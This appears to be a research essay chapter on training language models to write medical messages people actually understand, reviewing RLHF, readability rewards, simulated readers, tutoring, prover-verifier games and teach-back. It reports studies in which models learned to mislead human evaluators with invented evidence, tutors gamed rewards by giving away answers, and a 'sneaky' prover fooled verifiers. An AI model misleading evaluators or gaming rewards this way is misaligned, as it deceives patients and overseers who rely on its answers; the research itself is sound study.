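Preference training already rewards answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes. In one task, a small Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In a second task, another small model wrote programs, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether each one worked.

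The team trained the question-answering model on two rewards, one based on general preferences that chatbot users had expressed and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. It rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
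|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering model's invented evidence was more convincing to evaluators, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators spent about as long on the answers as before, so they had not become careless.

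When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from training itself. The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The experiment also tested whether people could judge an answer, which is different from understanding it. Judging answers still matters, though, because a patient who believes a wrong instruction about her tablets is worse off than one who finds it confusing and calls to check.

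Double-turn preferences show judges what happens after a clarifying question, so their approval is better informed. But judges can still approve of a conversation that leaves the user mistaken.

### Readability

A readability formula can't be charmed by a confident tone, and it costs almost nothing to run on millions of answers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, used one as a training reward for three small models that answer patients' questions about topics such as smoking, sleep and cholesterol:

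reward = −(*α* × |grade − 6| + *β* × share of technical terms + *γ* × triviality)

"Grade" is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, and the three Greek letters set how much each part counts. The model loses reward as its answer moves away from a sixth-grade level in either direction and as a larger share of its words comes from a medical dictionary. Triviality is 1 for an answer with no real content and 0 otherwise. Without the triviality term, a model could score well by saying very little.

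The most effective version of the training directed more of the reward signal at technical terms. On average, it lowered the grade level by 41.4% and the share of technical terms by 73.3% compared with the original models.

To check whether the answers still contained the necessary information, the team had GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions from reference answers that experts had reviewed. GPT-4o-mini then tried to answer the questions using only the text being tested. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on text from two of the models, first when the team only asked them for sixth-grade text and then after training.

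| Type of question | Llama 3.1 8B, asked | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen 2.5 7B, asked | Qwen 2.5 7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 73.0% | 64.8% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Facts | 74.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 76.3% |
| Definitions | 86.6% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 91.0% |
| Reasons | 82.6% | 75.4% | 79.7% | 82.6% |

Llama lost accuracy on every type of question, while Qwen gained. A likely reason is that Qwen had oversimplified when asked for easy text. Its advice was written at a grade 3.6 reading level, and training raised that to 5.3, which left room for more content. Even so, Qwen's answers after training scored lower than those it originally gave without being asked to simplify.

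In one example, a trained model answered a question about cholesterol drugs by naming statins and covering the other classes in one vague sentence. A patient who takes one of the other drugs would find that answer easy to read but of little use. The reward did not penalize the model for leaving those drugs out. No patients read any of the answers, and the accuracy figures depend on a language model used in their place.

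### Simulated readers

Having a model answer questions about a text is at least better than asking it whether the text is clear. *JRE-L* (2025) describes a system in which several models cooperate to write science journalism. When models were first asked to rate two articles, they rated them as similarly readable, although one left its key technical term unexplained. A smaller model then took notes on each article, and its notes on the clearer one were better.

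A good objection to simulated readers is that they know too much. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 who had taken reading tests. Among the half of the pupils used for the comparison, 68.7% of answers were correct, while GPT-5.4, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, got 97.4% right. A reward from such a reader would be near its maximum whatever the text was like, so training would have little to improve.

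Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap between the models' accuracy and the pupils' by limiting the models' memory. Each model read a text, wrote down at most four facts and then answered from those notes alone. Average accuracy came within about 3 percentage points of the pupils' with the best of the six models they tried, but was still 13 points away with GPT-5.4.

A simulated reader used as a reward also has to be confused by the same things as real readers, which is harder than matching their average. The difficulty of each question for one half of the pupils correlated at 0.90 with its difficulty for the other half. The best simulated readers predicted which questions the pupils found hard only slightly better than random guessing did, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.41. Guessing probably did this well because a guess succeeds more often on a true-or-false question than on one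 with several boxes to tick.

Readers with low literacy may be especially hard for a model to imitate. According to *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026), a paper on reading charts, a model given a "low-literacy" persona produces text associated with descriptions of difficulty without having that difficulty itself. People who can't read a chart seldom write about the experience, so the training data contain few examples of their mistakes.

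A simulated reader can still be useful for discarding weak drafts. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) used one in *KnowledgeGain* to select training examples for a model that writes science news. They first tested 30 students before and after reading, then adjusted the simulation until its pattern of right answers, wrong answers and "I do not know" resembled the students'. Two changes helped most: adding "I do not know" as an option, and having the simulated reader give a probability for each answer, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Telling it to act like a student had almost no effect.

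The team trained the news writer on articles from which the simulated readers had learned something. They then gave real people articles from the news writer and from the strongest automated alternative, and asked them the same comprehension questions before and after reading.

| Measure | Alternative | Trained on selected articles | Chance of a difference this large if there were no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
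| Correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% | – |
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | 3% |
| Gain in percentage points | 44.6 | 45.7 | 70% |
| Share of the possible gain | 71.9% | 77.7% | 5% |

The last row shows each reader's gain as a share of the most she could have gained, since someone who starts at 80% can rise by only 20 points. The improvement is small and depends on that choice of measure. It also can't be credited to the simulated readers alone, because the alternative writer had no comparable training on example articles. Soós and colleagues found that the simulation predicted which system would do better overall but was poor at predicting which topics it would do better on. They therefore treat the simulation as a filter during development and use people for the final test.

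### What a model learns from an easy student

Tutoring research shows how a model can exploit a reward based on correct answers. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small Qwen model to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. When the only reward was whether the student solved the problem after the conversation, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. The student's success rate rose by 36 percentage points, mostly because the student copied the solutions. When training also heavily penalized conversations that judge models rated as bad teaching, the tutor gave away the solution in 5.4% of conversations, and the student's success rate rose by 21 points.

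A clinic has no reason to hide the answer from a patient, who needs to know which tablets to stop and isn't preparing for an exam. A model writing a medicine message could instead game the reward by writing only for the test questions. If it knows the question will be "How many tablets should you take each morning?", it can repeat "one tablet each morning" and neglect everything else. The model therefore must not see the questions before it writes the message.

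Training simulated students on the records of individual learners can make them more realistic. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *StudentSim*. In chess, their simulations predicted a particular player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating that player. Experts also rated a chess tutor trained with the new simulations as more accurate and better at guiding players than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

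One of Yang and colleagues' measures may be a poor guide to human learning. Their new simulated players switched to the recommended move 91% of the time after a tutor's advice, and they count a higher figure as better. Real players may be more stubborn or more easily confused, and a tutor that practices on very compliant students may not learn to notice when an explanation has failed. The experts rated the tutor's advice, so the study doesn't show that anyone's chess improved. An earlier tutoring project, *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), likewise raised the predicted number of correct student replies and left a test with real students for later.

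### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

OpenAI researchers turned the limits of a smaller model into an advantage in 2024. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, wanted solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that people could check. They repeated two steps over several rounds:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
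2. Train a much larger model to convince the verifier in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones.

The solutions from each round joined the verifier's training examples for the next, so it gradually became harder to fool.

For comparison, the team trained the larger model only to reach the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate. Training with the verifier also made the model much better at mathematics, and people could check its helpful solutions about as well as those it had written before training. It was still less accurate than the version trained only for right answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

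A verifier with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power worked well. Verifiers with a ten-thousandth as much, or as much as the larger model, led to solutions that were hard to follow, although poor settings may have contributed. A simulated patient may likewise need to be weak enough to get confused but strong enough to learn from a good explanation.

Checking a solution is a narrower skill than understanding it, and unlike a mathematics problem, everyday medical advice has no answer key. But the sneaky role could still be useful here. A developer could train one model to write messages about medicines that seem clear but mislead readers, test them on real readers, and add the ones that succeed to the simulated reader's training. This would directly target answers that stop people asking questions because they seem complete.

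### Human readers and teach-back

Real readers are the best test, but they are much too slow to score every draft. The mathematics tutor had 10,000 training problems, and the researchers simulated eight conversations for each, so one pass would produce 80,000 conversations. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 6,600 hours. Guidroz and colleagues needed thousands of people to compare versions of about 30 texts. It is more realistic to have people test a sample of drafts, use their results to correct a simulated reader, and have the simulated reader score the rest.

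Multiple-choice questions keep the cost down but can hint at the answer. Teach-back avoids this by having readers supply the content themselves. In a clinic it works as follows:

1. The clinician explains one or two points, such as which tablets to stop.
2. She asks the patient to put them in his own words, and presents this as a check on her explanation, not on him. For example, "I want to be sure I was clear. What will you take tomorrow morning?"
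3. She compares his reply with the points he needs to know.
4. If he has missed something, she explains it again in a different way.
5. She asks again, and moves on once he can state it correctly.

Clark and Brennan would call the patient's reply positive evidence of understanding. Systematic reviews have generally found that teach-back improves patients' knowledge and recall, but its effects on later outcomes such as readmissions are less consistent. Most of this research involves clinicians talking to patients, so it is only indirect evidence about written exchanges with an AI system.

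An AI system could add the question in step 2 to a message and compare the patient's reply with her medication list. For training, the score should come from her first reply, before any correction. If the final reply counted, the model could coach every reader until she repeated the right phrase, and a poor first explanation wouldn't lower its score. The question must also be open-ended. "You'll stop the white ones, won't you?" encourages even someone who doesn't know which ones are meant to say yes.

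### Explaining jointly with the reader

Telling a model to check understanding isn't enough to make it do so well. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) had people talk with Llama 3.1 70B for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle. They instructed the model only to explain the topic to some people, and for others also to find out what the person did and didn't understand and adapt to it. The analysis covers 277 participants.

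| Measure | Simple instructions | Instructions to check and adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Rating of how jointly the model explained (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Own rating of understanding afterward (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers about the topic | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers on applying it | 67.0% | 69.5% |

With the longer instructions, the model asked more questions, wrote shorter replies and got participants to explain more themselves. Participants noticed the difference, but they did not understand more on average.

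Part of the reason may be that the model adapted inconsistently. In 14 of the conversations with the longer instructions, participants signaled that they hadn't understood something. Measured by a readability formula, the model's next explanations were about 15% simpler for sleep and about 14% simpler for black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto. These figures are rough because there were so few conversations. The researchers also read nine conversations closely and found that participants often had to do extra work before the model detected what they needed.

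The average scores were equal, but the longer instructions may have helped some people. With those instructions, more participants scored at both the top and the bottom. People who explained more of the topic themselves tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.16), and those who already understood the topic may have been readier to explain it. The experiment tested one 2024 model that was given instructions. It didn't train the model on whether participants understood, so it didn't reward the model for finding checks that worked.

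### Later action

The most meaningful result for the blood pressure patient is which tablets she takes. Pharmacy records could show whether she renewed the prescription for the white tablets, and readings at home could show whether her blood pressure had dropped too far. But this evidence arrives weeks later and depends on many things besides whether she understood the message. For example, she may have understood it but been unable to afford the new tablet.

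Readers can also act correctly without understanding an answer. A message warning a patient that even one more white tablet could cause a stroke might get her to stop taking them, but leave her too frightened to take the new tablet when she feels dizzy. Checking what readers do later is therefore better suited to auditing a finished system than to scoring each answer, and it needs to be paired with a comprehension test.

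### A reward in symbols

A workable reward could combine tested comprehension with limits on what the model may sacrifice to raise it:

*R* = *U* − *k* × *t*, provided that *A* ≥ *A*₀ and *V* ≥ *V*₀

- *U* is the share of questions that readers answer correctly, using questions the writing model has not seen.
- *t* is the average reading time in minutes.
- *k* is how much comprehension an extra minute of reading has to gain to be worthwhile.
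- *A* is the share of the answer's statements that are accurate, and *A*₀ is the minimum allowed.
- *V* is the share of critical points that the text contains, and *V*₀ is the minimum allowed.

An answer that misses either minimum gets −1, whatever its other scores. Someone other than the model that writes the message has to list the critical points and write the questions, using the patient's record, not the message. Otherwise, if the message left out the white tablets, the questions would leave them out too.

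Data from Soós and colleagues show what choosing *k* involves. After reading a professional news article about a piece of research, students answered 80.3% of questions correctly, compared with 75.2% after reading the scientific abstract and 48.6% after a post or thread on X. The average reading times were 168, 92 and 36 seconds. Moving from the social media post to the abstract therefore gained about 28 percentage points per extra minute, and moving from the abstract to the article gained about 4. If *k* is 0.05, or 5 points a minute, the abstract wins narrowly. If *k* is 0.03, the article does. (The difference in learning between the article and the abstract could be due to chance.)

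For a medicine that could cause harm, *k* should be close to zero, since saving a patient a minute isn't worth the risk that they faint. For the clinic's opening hours, it should be high. Setting *k* this way also addresses the objection that readers often want only an answer. Someone who asks when the clinic closes has understood the reply if she knows the time, so the questions would test only that. Adding a paragraph on the history of the building would lower the reward.

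### Three versions of the medicine message

Suppose the clinic tries three versions of its message, each on 100 similar patients:

- The polished version is the original reply, with its headings and the phrase "replaces your current antihypertensive". It ends, "That is everything you need to know."
- The short version reads, "Take one new tablet each morning. Call us if you feel faint."
- The specific version begins, "Stop taking your old white tablets. Take one new tablet each morning instead." It then gives the names on both boxes, the reason for the change and when to call.

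The numbers below are invented, with *k* set at 0.05. *V*₀ requires all three critical points: to stop the white tablets, to take the new one each morning, and to call if faint.

| Version | Follow-up questions | School grade | Comprehension, *U* | Reading time | Reward, *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 8 | 8 | 0.60 | 2 minutes | 0.50 |
| Short | 12 | 3 | 0.60 | 30 seconds | −1 (omits a critical point) |
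| Specific | 18 | 5 | 0.85 | 1.5 minutes | 0.78 |

A clinic that wants the fewest follow-up questions would rank the polished version first and the specific one last, because patients who learn from the specific version that they must stop a medicine want to know what to do with the leftover tablets. A readability formula would rank the short version first and the polished one last. The reward ranks the specific version first and the short one last.

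Without the minimum for critical points, the short version would score 0.58 and beat the polished one, because the time it saves would make up for the instruction it leaves out. The polished version meets the minimum because its text contains the instruction, even if many patients miss it. It would probably fail a stricter rule, such as one requiring 90% of tested readers to get each critical point right.

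These numbers show that the rankings can differ, but they don't measure how often that would happen. Often the clearest message would also be easy to read and prompt few questions. A model could eventually game this reward too, for example by learning what kinds of questions the testers tend to ask. Testers can slow this down by regularly writing new questions and by including tasks, such as choosing tomorrow's tablets from photographs.

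### Checks in products people already use

Operators of deployed systems can't test every reader, but they can test a sample. A clinic could add the question "Which tablets will you take tomorrow morning?" to a random 1 in 20 of its messages about medicines. Even if every reply were eligible, a patient who writes 2.5 messages a year, the average in the Epic records, would see the question about once every eight years. Patients who write often would see it more, and the clinic could cap the number for each person. The burden on staff would be heavier, because someone has to act when a patient's answer reveals a mistake, but the clinic would otherwise have missed that mistake.

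Small samples give rough estimates. If 30% of 50 replies show a misunderstanding, the true figure could plausibly be from about 17% to 43%. With 400 replies, the range narrows to about 26% to 34%. Patients who don't reply may also have understood less than those who do, so the clinic should telephone some of them before it trusts the result.

Operators should also count repeat contacts through any channel, which Intercom's rule for assumed resolution does not require. A clinic could look for calls, portal messages, visits and emergency care about the same problem in the two weeks after an answer, and read a sample to see which came from confusion and which were new questions. This count would still miss the patient who takes both tablets and never seeks help.

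Results need to be broken down by literacy level, because an average can rise while the people who most need help fall further behind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 readers have adequate health literacy and 90% of them understand a message, compared with 40% of the other 20, so 80% understand overall. A rewrite that raises understanding to 95% in the first group but lowers it to 30% in the second lifts the total to 82%, and training a model on the total would reward that rewrite. A clinic could group patients with the single question about medical forms that Savitz and colleagues used. It would then need to check a larger share of the messages sent to patients with low literacy, since a random sample would include few of them.
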